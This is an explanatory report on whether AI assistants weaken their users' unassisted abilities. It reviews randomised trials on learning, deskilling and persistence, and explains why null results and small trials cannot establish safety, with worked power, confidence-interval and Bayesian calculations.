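# What evidence could show that an AI assistant does not degrade its users' cognition

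## What would it mean for an AI assistant to degrade cognition?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and code, and work through problems when users ask in ordinary language. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, the broader category that includes these assistants. People sometimes ask assistants to do thinking they would otherwise have done themselves, and psychologists, teachers and doctors have begun to ask whether people who do this for months or years become worse at thinking without help. A developer, school or regulator may want to know whether anyone could show that a particular assistant leaves its users' abilities intact.

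Cognition is mental work such as remembering, paying attention, reasoning and planning. An assistant degrades a person's cognition if that person can now do less without it than they could have done had they never used it. The relevant measure is therefore unassisted performance, or how well the person does a task without the assistant. Performance with the assistant can mislead because the assistant may be doing the work. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) distinguish assisted performance from retained competence and write that a team can produce better work with AI while its members become less able to check that work or do it themselves.

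### Four things that could get worse

People use "degrade" for several different changes, and an assistant could cause one without causing the others.

A beginner who uses an AI assistant may fail to learn a skill. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, suggest that a trainee radiologist who learns to read scans with software that highlights suspicious regions may never become as good at spotting them as unaided training would have made them. The trainee may still read scans better every month, and the loss is the additional skill they would have gained without the software. Psychologists separate learning from performance for this reason. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour, and performance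 as the temporary fluctuations that a teacher can observe during or immediately after practice. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well, and cannot use the material later.

An expert may lose a skill they already have, which Chalkidis and Søgaard describe as a gradual and partial wasting away. This can happen even if the expert keeps doing the task. Macnamara and colleagues imagine a surgeon who operates regularly and successfully with an AI aid, but no longer practises the parts of the job it has taken over, such as finding anatomical landmarks or choosing a technique. Because the operations go well, the surgeon has little reason to suspect a decline. Medical writers call this loss "deskilling" and a beginner's failure to learn "never-skilling".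 *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, which credits Berzin and Topol with setting out these risks together, also lists "mis-skilling", in which someone learns a distorted version of a skill by absorbing the software's mistakes.

General capacities such as memory, attention and reasoning differ from skills because people use them in almost everything they do. If an assistant worsened someone's attention, they would do worse even at tasks it had never helped with, such as playing chess or following a conversation. Theorists disagree about whether digital tools can have this effect. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard's survey of the debate, Spitzer and others argue that heavy reliance on such tools causes a broad decline, particularly in adolescents, while the philosophers Clark and Chalmers hold that a reliable tool can become a working part of a person's mind and extend it. Sparrow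 and colleagues take a position in between, that people adapt to tools such as search engines, possibly with some harm to memory. There is reason to expect general capacities to hold up better than skills, because a skill decays without practice, whereas the rest of life exercises attention and memory. An assistant would presumably have to replace a great deal of a person's thinking to weaken these capacities. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) describes worries about the long-term weakening of unpractised abilities as "mainly speculative" so far.

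Finally, a person may keep an ability but lose the willingness to use it when the work gets hard. Test scores can obscure the difference, because an abandoned question earns the same mark as a wrong answer. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate the two by giving participants a "skip" button and telling them that wrong answers carried no penalty. They treated a skip as a decision to stop trying, and so as a measure of persistence independent of ability. The separation is probably imperfect, since people will skip more often when a problem is beyond them. But persistence deserves its own measurement, because people build skills by working through difficulty. Liu and colleagues propose that users come to expect immediate answers and so miss the experience of getting through a hard problem alone. If that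 is right, someone who gives up sooner today will also learn less over the following years.

### Cognitive offloading

The usual explanation for all of these effects starts from cognitive offloading, which means using a tool or other physical action to reduce the mental work a task demands. The standard definition, from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), covers both setting a phone reminder and tilting your head to look at a rotated picture. People did this long before computers. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) mentions diaries, sticky notes, and leaving an object by the front door so as not to forget it in the morning.

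Offloading often helps. People don't reliably remember what they intend to do, and a written reminder makes up for this. Offloading also frees working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind, for the parts of a task that need thought. A pupil who uses a calculator for long division can focus on the structure of the problem.

Any harm comes from the same saving of effort. People learn to solve problems by solving them, and a learner who receives a finished solution has not worked any of it out. Yan and colleagues add that reducing mental load does not by itself lead people to use the freed capacity to think more deeply about the material. They also worry about students who let an assistant check their work. A student who asks an assistant to compare a draft with the marking criteria gets a better draft, but misses the practice that teaches people to judge their own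 writing.

Whether offloading does damage depends on what a person hands over and what they were supposed to be practising. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a student who asks for the complete answer with one who asks how to approach the problem. The second student still gets most of the practice. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) draws a similar distinction between a calculator, which usually takes over a small routine part of a larger task, and a navigation system, which does nearly all the work of finding the way. Generative AI can do either, since it can correct the spelling in an essay or write the essay. This makes it hard to certify an assistant as safe, because the same program may affect two people very differently depending on how they use it.

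Degradation in this sense is sometimes acceptable, so whether it occurs is a separate question from whether it is worth accepting. Kelly and Burkell think the calculator is a reasonable trade-off because, although some arithmetic may weaken, pupils gain time for harder mathematics. Macnamara and colleagues allow that losing a skill may matter little in a field where AI comes close to the best possible performance. The loss matters more in medicine, where a new virus can cause symptoms that no system has been trained on, and wherever the software can fail or go offline.

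### Temporary dips and lasting losses

Someone who does badly in the first minutes after an assistant is taken away has not necessarily lost any cognitive ability. Riva and colleagues point out that such a drop in performance may reflect motivation or adjustment to changed conditions. People may be annoyed, or used to another way of working.

Florean and colleagues designed route-planning experiments in which participants had to find short routes between places on a paper map. With a pen, a planner can mark every stop and then see a rough route almost at a glance. Without one, the planner has to hold the stops in memory and build the route piece by piece. Someone who loses the pen halfway through must change method, and the researchers expected this to be harder than gaining a pen halfway through. While adjusting, that person might plan several poor routes in a row even though their ability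 to plan is undamaged.

A lasting loss is a fall in ability that remains after a period without the assistant. Soderstrom and Bjork note that early learning theorists judged how much of a skill remained partly by how fast a person could relearn it. A skill that seems lost may return after an afternoon's practice, so researchers have to test people again later to tell a temporary dip from a lasting loss, and they have to decide how long to wait. If participants practise during the weeks without the assistant, they may recover, and the later test will then show little about people who never take such a break. A temporary dip can also harm others, as when a doctor's diagnostic software fails in the middle of a shift and a patient needs care before the doctor's skill can recover. But claims that AI erodes the mind are about lasting loss, and the existing evidence, which according to Riva and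 colleagues mostly covers minutes to weeks, is of little use for judging them.

### Compared with what?

Degradation is defined relative to the abilities the same person would have had without the assistant. Nobody can observe those abilities, which philosophers and statisticians call the counterfactual.

Comparing users with their own past doesn't show how they would have done without the assistant. If a language student gains 10 marks over a year with an assistant but would have gained 20 without it, the assistant has halved her gain. An 80-year-old whose memory declines over a year of using one might have declined just as much anyway. Comparing users with non-users is also unreliable, because people choose whether to use a tool. Kelly and Burkell describe how people with a poor sense of direction rely more on satellite navigation, and how relying on it may in turn weaken their sense of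 direction. A survey alone would show that heavy users navigate badly, but not whether their heavy use is a cause or an effect.

Researchers also have to say what "without the assistant" means. The alternative might be working alone, searching the web, asking a colleague or using another AI product. An assistant could leave its users worse off than people who worked alone but no worse off than people who used a search engine.

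Macnamara and colleagues describe a thought experiment that avoids most of these difficulties. Learners are randomly assigned to practise a task with or without a good AI assistant, and later everyone is tested without it. The learners who had the assistant would probably do well during practice, but only the test would show how much they could do alone. Nobody can see how any one learner would have done under the other arrangement. However, the group that practised without the assistant can stand in for the group that had it, so comparing their test results gives an estimate of the average effect.

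### An invented trial

Suppose researchers want to find out whether using an assistant for three months changes how well people reason alone. They recruit 200 office workers and randomly assign 100 to use the assistant and 100 to go without it. Because every worker has the same chance of landing in either group, the groups start out alike on average in motivation, ability, and even traits that nobody measured.

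Suppose one group uses an AI assistant for three months and another goes without. Everyone then takes the same reasoning test, marked out of 100, with no assistant. The group that went without averages 70 and the assistant group averages 68. Whether two marks is a large gap depends on how much people's scores vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. In many tests, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. If the SD here is 10 marks, the gap is 0.2 SD. This is the effect size, the difference between groups as a fraction of the SD, and it lets researchers compare tests that use different scales. On an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points, 0.2 SD is 3 points.

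A different shuffle would have produced a somewhat different gap. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 such studies. For the office workers, the interval runs from a loss of 4.8 marks to a gain of 0.8. Researchers may also run a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap of at least two marks in either direction if the assistant made no difference. Here it would do so about 16 times in 100. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant only when that figure is below 5 in 100, so they would report no significant difference between the groups.

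They might have reported the same result even if the assistant were harming its users. Power is the probability that a trial reaches its intended conclusion when that conclusion is true. If the assistant lowers its users' scores by two marks on average, a trial with 100 people in each group has only about a 29% chance of producing a significant result. To raise the chance to 80%, a common target, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group. Careful experimenters do this calculation before recruiting anyone. Florean and colleagues calculated that 136 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in their first route-planning experiment, and recruited 142 in case they had to exclude some.

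### Why safety is harder to show than harm

One well-run trial in which a group of users ends up worse at something is enough to show that an assistant can cause harm. The claim that an assistant does not degrade cognition is much broader, because it covers every ability, type of user, and length and manner of use. The four kinds of degradation, three groups of users (students, experienced professionals and older adults), two kinds of request (for answers or for guidance) and three durations (a week, a year and a decade) already make 72 combinations. A trial of one combination is evidence about the others only if there is reason to think their results would be similar.

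Findings of harm do not always generalise either, and Liu and colleagues caution against reading their own experiments as evidence about all tasks. But this is less of a problem for a critic who says that an assistant can do damage than for a developer who says that it does none, because only the developer's claim has to hold everywhere.

Even within a single combination, a confidence interval narrows as a trial grows but never closes to a single point. The researchers with 200 office workers could not exclude a loss of 4.8 marks. With 20,000 workers and no gap between the groups, they could exclude a loss of half a mark but not a tenth of a mark. A trial can establish at most that any loss is smaller than a stated amount, and somebody has to decide in advance how small that amount must be.

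## What have experiments found so far?

In randomised experiments on AI and learning, people with AI did slightly better on average. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) compared the results of their own trial with 22 estimates from 13 such experiments and calculated an average gain of 0.18 SD. They also cite a review of 747 trials of educational programmes, which found a median gain of 0.10 SD. The estimates for AI range widely, and some are clear losses. An average gain does not show that an assistant does no damage, because some users could still be losing a great deal. The most useful trials here are those that took the assistant away and tested people alone.

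### Tests taken minutes after the assistant disappears

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

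That figure is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who knew basic fractions. Someone in the control group who couldn't do fractions would fail this check, but someone in the AI group could pass it by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. If the two groups began with equal shares of people who would fail the check unaided, and such people solve one in five of the test problems, then by a rough calculation the AI group would have averaged about 61% even if the AI had affected nobody. That is close to the 57% that Liu and colleagues observed.

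The researchers noticed the problem and designed their second experiment to avoid it. All 667 participants took a short test of easy fractions before anyone had AI, and the researchers based exclusions on that test, this time removing 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, so that both groups had the same interruption. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%, a loss of 0.20 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). This is the better estimate for fractions, although one of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem, so remembering a calculation they had just done may have helped the controls. A third experiment, with 201 people and reading questions from practice material for the SAT (an American college entrance exam), found a loss of 0.42 SD.

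The AI groups also skipped more of the test problems, which the researchers used as a measure of persistence. The skip rates were 20% against 11% in the first experiment, 10% against 7% in the second and 8% against 1% in the third. The difference in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. Participants received a flat fee however well they did, so people with more at stake might give up less readily.

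Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a similar loss in an experiment at a large high school in Turkey, where the marks did count towards students' grades. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, a version of the same chatbot instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

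Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the controls in practice but 17% lower (0.19 SD) in the exam. They did not believe they had learned less. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the controls in practice and almost the same in the exam.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 skilled programmers learning Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both. The group with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on a quiz straight afterwards, a difference of 0.74 SD. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the research, notes that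 the quiz covered concepts participants had used only minutes before. The result therefore shows that programmers with the assistant understood less of what they had just built, but the study did not test how much either group would remember a month later.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. During a 20-minute middle phase, one group worked alone, a second could get hints for a few points each, and a third could get hints for many points each. When all three groups worked alone afterwards, they were equally accurate, but the group that had been offered hints for a few points took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 seconds for the group that had never had hints. An accuracy score alone would have missed this difference. The group that had been offered hints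 for many points took 87 seconds, so simply having help available did not slow people down.

### Tests taken days or weeks later

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a short presentation on a topic in AI. A random half could use ChatGPT, and the other half could use only course notes, books, library databases and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited them back without saying why and gave them a 20-question test. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

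Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though about equal numbers dropped out of each group. Barcaui did not check whether the control group avoided AI, and most of the students were frequent users of it. If some of the control group used it, the true loss may be larger than the measured one. Barcaui also argues that ChatGPT users forgot faster, but nobody tested the students at the end of the two weeks, so the ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place.

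Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes in a supervised lab to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use any AI tool, and about two thirds of those did. The students with access scored 0.27 SD higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and they were ahead by the same amount when tested without AI a week later.

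Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, since students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded the rule-breakers, the gain was between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how they identified them. They also cite two earlier trials that each found a gain of 0.41 SD on a delayed test, one on writing cover letters after 24 hours and the other on modifying computer code after a week.

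The difference in study time probably explains part of the conflict between these results and Barcaui's. The Middlebury students had a fixed slot with little else to do, and both groups used nearly all of it. Barcaui's students could stop whenever their presentation was ready, and the ChatGPT group stopped after an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the control group. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in scores fell from 1.1 points to about 0.65 on a ten-point scale. So an assistant could help people learn more per hour but still leave them knowing less because they study for fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes make this point about their own results and do not conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

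Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, ran a four-month experiment in which 54 people wrote essays using an AI assistant, a search engine or no tools. Each person kept the same condition for the first three sessions, and scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. The AI group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, and struggled to quote from essays they had just written. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used AI wrote alone and those who had written alone used AI. The people who switched from AI to writing alone again showed reduced connectivity.

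This is weak evidence that AI damaged anyone's abilities. The last session had only 18 people, split into two groups. The former AI users were writing without help for the first time in the experiment, while the people who started without tools had already done so three times. Lower connectivity may also only mean that someone is making less effort. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also argue for a more conservative interpretation in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

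### What people asked for

Several of these researchers looked at how participants had used the assistant and found that the losses were concentrated among those who asked it for complete answers. In the second fraction experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly used it this way later solved 65% of the test problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%.

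Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers and identified six patterns of use. Average quiz scores were 24% to 39% in the patterns where people relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and 65% to 86% where they asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves. Two of the high scorers had the assistant generate the code, which would have looked much like what the lowest scorers did, but then asked it questions until they understood it.

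Contractor and Reyes used conversation logs to separate students who worked with the AI from those who had it do the work. On a knowledge test a week later, the first group scored 0.29 SD above the controls and the second 0.19 SD above, though neither gain was statistically significant on its own. So having the AI do the work did not push these students below the control group. Their essays were 0.54 SD better than the controls' while they had AI, but no better a week later without it. Contractor and Reyes also cite Strömberg and colleagues, who found that AI raised homework marks and lowered exam marks, mainly among students whose fast and unusually good homework suggested that they had outsourced it.

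The programming trial and the Middlebury trial don't establish that an assistant is safe as long as people ask it for help and not for answers. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for hints may differ from people who ask for answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, makes this objection to both trials. It also describes a 117-person trial in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT monitored their own work less but showed no detectable difference in what they learned. A trial of that size could easily miss a small loss.

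The fraction experiment gives direct evidence of this self-selection. The 12% of the AI group who reported never using the assistant solved 89% of the test problems, compared with about 77% for the control group, who also worked alone. These non-users were evidently better at fractions or more motivated, though the pretest had not detected this. The people who asked for hints may also have been stronger than average, in which case the hints could have done some harm that isn't visible in their scores. Because access to the AI was randomised, the experiment shows that it lowered the group's average by six points, but not how that loss was divided among the different kinds of user.

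To investigate the cause, Wu and colleagues measured how long each person worked on a puzzle before buying a hint. People who spent a larger share of their time working independently improved more. The number of hints they bought was not clearly related to improvement after adjusting for initial ability and independent effort. This fits the idea that harm comes from missed practice, but people chose how long to work before buying a hint, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

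### Assistants that act as tutors

A stronger test is to randomise the assistant's behaviour. Bastani and colleagues did this by giving some classes GPT Tutor, a chatbot that withheld answers, and others GPT Base, which did not. The exam loss was 0.19 SD with GPT Base and 0.01 SD with GPT Tutor, though the second figure is uncertain by about 0.1 SD in either direction.

Besides being less willing to give answers, GPT Tutor had correct solutions and notes on common mistakes supplied by the researchers, whereas GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. To test whether students did badly because GPT Base misled them, Bastani and colleagues checked whether exam results were worse on problems where it had tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. They found little sign of this. The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers think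 it more likely that students used the chatbot as a crutch.

Withholding answers prevented the loss, but students with GPT Tutor still learned no more than classmates with a textbook, even though they more than doubled their practice scores and believed they had done better in the exam. Tutor-like designs have produced gains in other trials. Contractor and Reyes list two trials of teacher-guided practice with a chatbot, which raised scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, and a tutor that worked from the course textbook, which raised them by 0.34.

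OpenAI has tested study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through material step by step and checks their understanding. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that over 300 college students prepared for exams in two subjects with either study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google and YouTube. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into their study time. The results show no sign of harm, but they deserve some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product and released them while analysis was still under way.

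These results are weaker evidence about ordinary life than they appear, because students outside a trial can close the tutor and open a plain chatbot. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that nobody used other websites or applications. Liu and colleagues expect tutor-style features to help only slightly, because people will still be tempted to ask for the answer. However, students in the Middlebury trial had unrestricted AI and still did better on average, which is a counterexample to the idea that only tutors are safe.

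### How much use the trials covered

The table compares the main trials. A minus sign means that people with AI did worse without it than the control group.

| Trial | People and task | Use of AI | Delay before the test | Result without AI | Kind of degradation tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 1 | 354 adults, fractions | About 10 minutes | None | −0.45 SD, probably inflated | Loss of an existing skill; loss of persistence |
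| Liu and colleagues, experiment 2 | 667 adults, fractions | About 10 minutes | None | −0.20 SD | Loss of an existing skill; loss of persistence |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 3 | 201 adults, reading | About 10 minutes | None | −0.42 SD | Loss of an existing skill; loss of persistence |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 students across all three groups, mathematics | Practice periods in four 90-minute sessions | None | −0.19 SD | Failure to learn |
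| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | As above | As above | None | −0.01 SD, no clear difference | Failure to learn |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new code library | Up to 35 minutes | None | −0.74 SD | Failure to learn |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 adults, logic puzzles | 20 minutes | A short break | Same accuracy, slower after cheap hints | Failure to learn |
| Barcaui | 120 students, 85 tested, facts about AI | Two weeks, 3.2 hours on average | 45 days | −0.68 SD | Failure to learn |
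| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students, unfamiliar technical topics | Up to 35 minutes | None, then one week | +0.27 SD both times | Failure to learn |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 people, 18 in the last session, essays | Three sessions over four months | Last session of the trial | Weaker brain connectivity | Loss of an existing skill, indirectly |
| OpenAI, study mode | Over 300 students, exam preparation | Nominal 40-minute sessions | Exam after studying | About 15% higher in one subject, no clear difference in the other | Failure to learn |

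These trials lasted from minutes to months, but no participant used the assistant for long. The Turkish students had six hours of sessions, only part of which was practice with the chatbot, and Barcaui's students averaged about three hours of study. An office worker who uses an assistant for an hour a day would exceed both totals in little more than a week.

Longer experiments are rare, and some do not compare people who use AI with people who don't. In a 12-week chess programme that Contractor and Reyes mention, researchers compared AI that offered tips at key moments with AI that players could consult whenever they liked. That can show which way of helping is better, but not whether players would have done better without AI. Researchers in Estonia are working with OpenAI on a study of nearly 20,000 students over several months.

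Even a large experiment needs to test what people can do without AI. Researchers at Bocconi University, in Italy, and OpenAI ran a randomised experiment in which more than 1,000 first-year students worked on a business case. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that ChatGPT raised marks by almost a full point on a five-point scale. But the students had ChatGPT available when they wrote the marked work, and the experiment did not test them later without it.

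Comparing short and long studies might show how effects change with longer use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant relationship between the length of an intervention and its effect. This is mildly reassuring, but it applies only to the durations the studies covered, and a gradual loss over years of daily use might not appear in any of them.

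Most of the trials tested whether people fail to learn something new, rather than whether they lose a skill they already have. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing for loss, since most adults learned fractions at school. But the controls had just practised for ten minutes, so they may have improved while the AI group stayed the same. In the second experiment, people who had asked for answers scored 11 points lower than on their own pretest, but the final problems were harder, so the drop may not reflect a loss of skill. The controls probably improved, since they scored about the same on both tests.

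Evidence that experienced professionals lose skills in their everyday work comes from observational studies, such as one of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The evidence on persistence comes from one set of three experiments by Liu and colleagues, two of which found a clear difference. There is almost no evidence on general capacities such as memory and attention. In every trial in the table, the final test covered the same subject matter or skill that people had worked on with the AI, so none of these trials could show whether using an assistant for one thing makes people worse at another.

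## What does a study that finds no harm tell us?

Some of these trials found no clear difference between people who had used an assistant and people who had not. Such a trial may have been too small to detect a loss, as with the 200 office workers. But researchers usually describe its result as "no significant effect" or "no evidence of harm", and readers can easily take either phrase to mean that the assistant is safe. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors about this mistake, which had long been common in medicine.

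### Trials that were too small

One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet: a drug called octreotide, and injections that close the veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. With so few patients, they had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if one treatment was better by the amount they had said would matter. A significance test also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when two treatments are identical, so the trial was about as likely to find a difference that didn't exist as one that did. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

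Altman and Bland also describe the case of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials of this type of treatment found a significant benefit, but reviewers who combined the results found that the treatment reduced deaths by 22%. Most of the trials had been too small to show this individually, and doctors took years to appreciate the drug's value.

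Waiting for significant evidence is often sensible with a new treatment, because patients keep the existing one in the meantime. It is less cautious with a suspected harm, because people can stay exposed during the wait, as in Altman and Bland's example of pesticide residues in drinking water. The same applies to AI assistants, which people are already using. When someone reports "no evidence that A causes B", Altman and Bland recommend asking whether anyone has looked and, if so, how large an effect is consistent with the data.

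### A trial of fraction practice

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues ran an online experiment with 704 adults in the UK. Everyone practised ten fraction problems, seeing the correct solution after each, and then solved six more without help. One group of 137 people had an AI assistant during practice, and a group of 146 had none. The other three groups had the assistant with added features meant to discourage people from asking it for answers. By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when asked.

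Maier and colleagues had predicted that the people with the assistant would do worse on the final test. They did slightly worse, solving 62% of the problems while the control group solved 65%. The odds of a correct answer were 20% lower with the assistant, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% lower to 51% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 24 times in 100, so the researchers reported that the assistant had not significantly affected performance and that there was "no evidence" of impairment.

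The unrounded gap was 2.57 percentage points. Scores had an SD of 32 points in the control group and 34 in the assistant group, or about 33 overall, so the gap was 2.57 / 33, or 0.08 SD. (The rounded percentages would give 0.09.) The uncertainty depends on the two SDs and the size of the groups:

√(0.32²/146 + 0.34²/137) ≈ 0.039

The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one such experiment to the next, is 3.9 percentage points, or 0.12 SD. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from a loss of 0.31 SD to a gain of 0.16 SD.

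Both no loss and the 0.20 SD loss that Liu and colleagues found in their better fraction experiment lie well inside that interval. The trial therefore can't distinguish an assistant that causes a loss of that size from one that causes none. The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.30 SD. A sample of that size has about a 52% chance of detecting a loss of 0.20 SD and a 21% chance of detecting a loss of 0.10 SD.

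The two fraction results don't differ by enough to need an explanation. One is a loss of 0.20 SD and the other a loss of 0.08 SD, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.15 SD. Two trials of the same assistant, on the same kind of people, would often differ by that much. Maier and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier findings of harm because participants had to ask explicitly for a complete answer. Fewer than 40% of those with the ordinary assistant ever did. This explanation may well be right, and it fits the evidence that losses are concentrated among people who ask for answers.

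The same wording also appears where the estimate points the other way. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports "no evidence" that earlier use of an AI assistant harmed people's performance once the assistant was gone. Among participants who had used AI, the more educated did 0.071 SD better than the controls, which was not significant, and the less educated improved modestly. A reader who sees only "no evidence" can't tell this result from a small loss.

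### How probable is a loss?

A confidence interval doesn't give the probability that the loss is large. Patra and Jha (2026) point out in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that statements of that kind need Bayesian methods. These methods start from a prior, which describes how plausible each size of effect was before the trial, and combine it with the data to get a posterior, which describes how plausible each size is afterwards.

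The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally plausible in advance. The posterior for the fraction trial is then a bell curve centred on a loss of 0.08 SD, with a spread of 0.12 SD. The probability that the assistant caused any loss is about 74%. The probability that the loss exceeds 0.1 SD is about 43%, and that it exceeds 0.2 SD about 15%. The researchers correctly reported this result as not significant, but these probabilities do not show that the assistant is safe.

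A flat prior is convenient but hard to believe, because it implies that ten practice problems were as likely to change people's scores by 3 SD as by 0.03 SD. A more reasonable prior concentrates on modest effects, but people will disagree about where to centre it. Someone impressed by the fraction experiments of Liu and colleagues might choose a loss of 0.20 SD, while someone impressed by the wider literature might choose a gain of 0.19 SD, the average across 14 studies in the October 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes's paper. The table shows what each of them should believe before and after the trial, if their prior is a bell curve with a spread of 0.2 SD.

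| Prior | Loss over 0.1 SD: before | After | Loss over 0.2 SD: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Not defined | 43% | Not defined | 15% |
| Centred on no effect | 31% | 34% | 16% | 8% |
| Centred on a gain of 0.19 SD | 7% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| Centred on a loss of 0.20 SD | 69% | 54% | 50% | 19% |

The trial should reassure the person who expected harm, whose probability of a loss above 0.2 SD falls from 50% to 19%. It should slightly worry the person who expected a gain. For the person who expected no effect, a large loss becomes half as likely, while the chance of a loss above 0.1 SD barely changes. A null result can therefore be useful evidence against a large loss but almost no evidence against a small one. The three still disagree afterwards because the trial is too small to outweigh their prior beliefs.

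### Can data support "no effect"?

A significance test can only reject the hypothesis of no effect or fail to reject it. A Bayes factor can count in favour of that hypothesis, because it measures how much more likely the observed data would be if one hypothesis were true than if another were.

The fraction trial's result is about 1.4 times as likely if the assistant had no effect as if it caused a loss of 0.20 SD, so it is hardly evidence against a loss of that size. But the result is 1.2 times as likely under a loss of 0.10 SD as under no effect.

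Researchers often don't want to commit themselves to a single size of effect, so they compare "exactly zero" with a whole range of possible effects. Patra and Jha illustrate this with a bell curve centred on zero. Applying their method to the fraction trial gives these results:

| Spread of possible effects | Bayes factor for no effect, against an effect in either direction | Against a loss only |
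|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 SD | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 SD | 6.9 | 4.6 |

The data are the same in every row. The factor grows because a wider range puts more of its probability on effects the trial clearly excludes, such as a loss of one SD, which makes "no effect" look better by comparison. A developer could therefore strengthen the apparent case for safety by comparing "no effect" with a range that includes implausibly large effects. The first row is the reasonable one for ten fraction problems, and Patra and Jha call a factor of about 2 weak evidence.

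A larger trial could provide much stronger evidence. If it had ten times as many people and the two groups had identical averages, the data would be more than a million times as likely under no effect as under a loss of 0.20 SD, which would settle that comparison. But the data would be only about 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under a loss of 0.05 SD.

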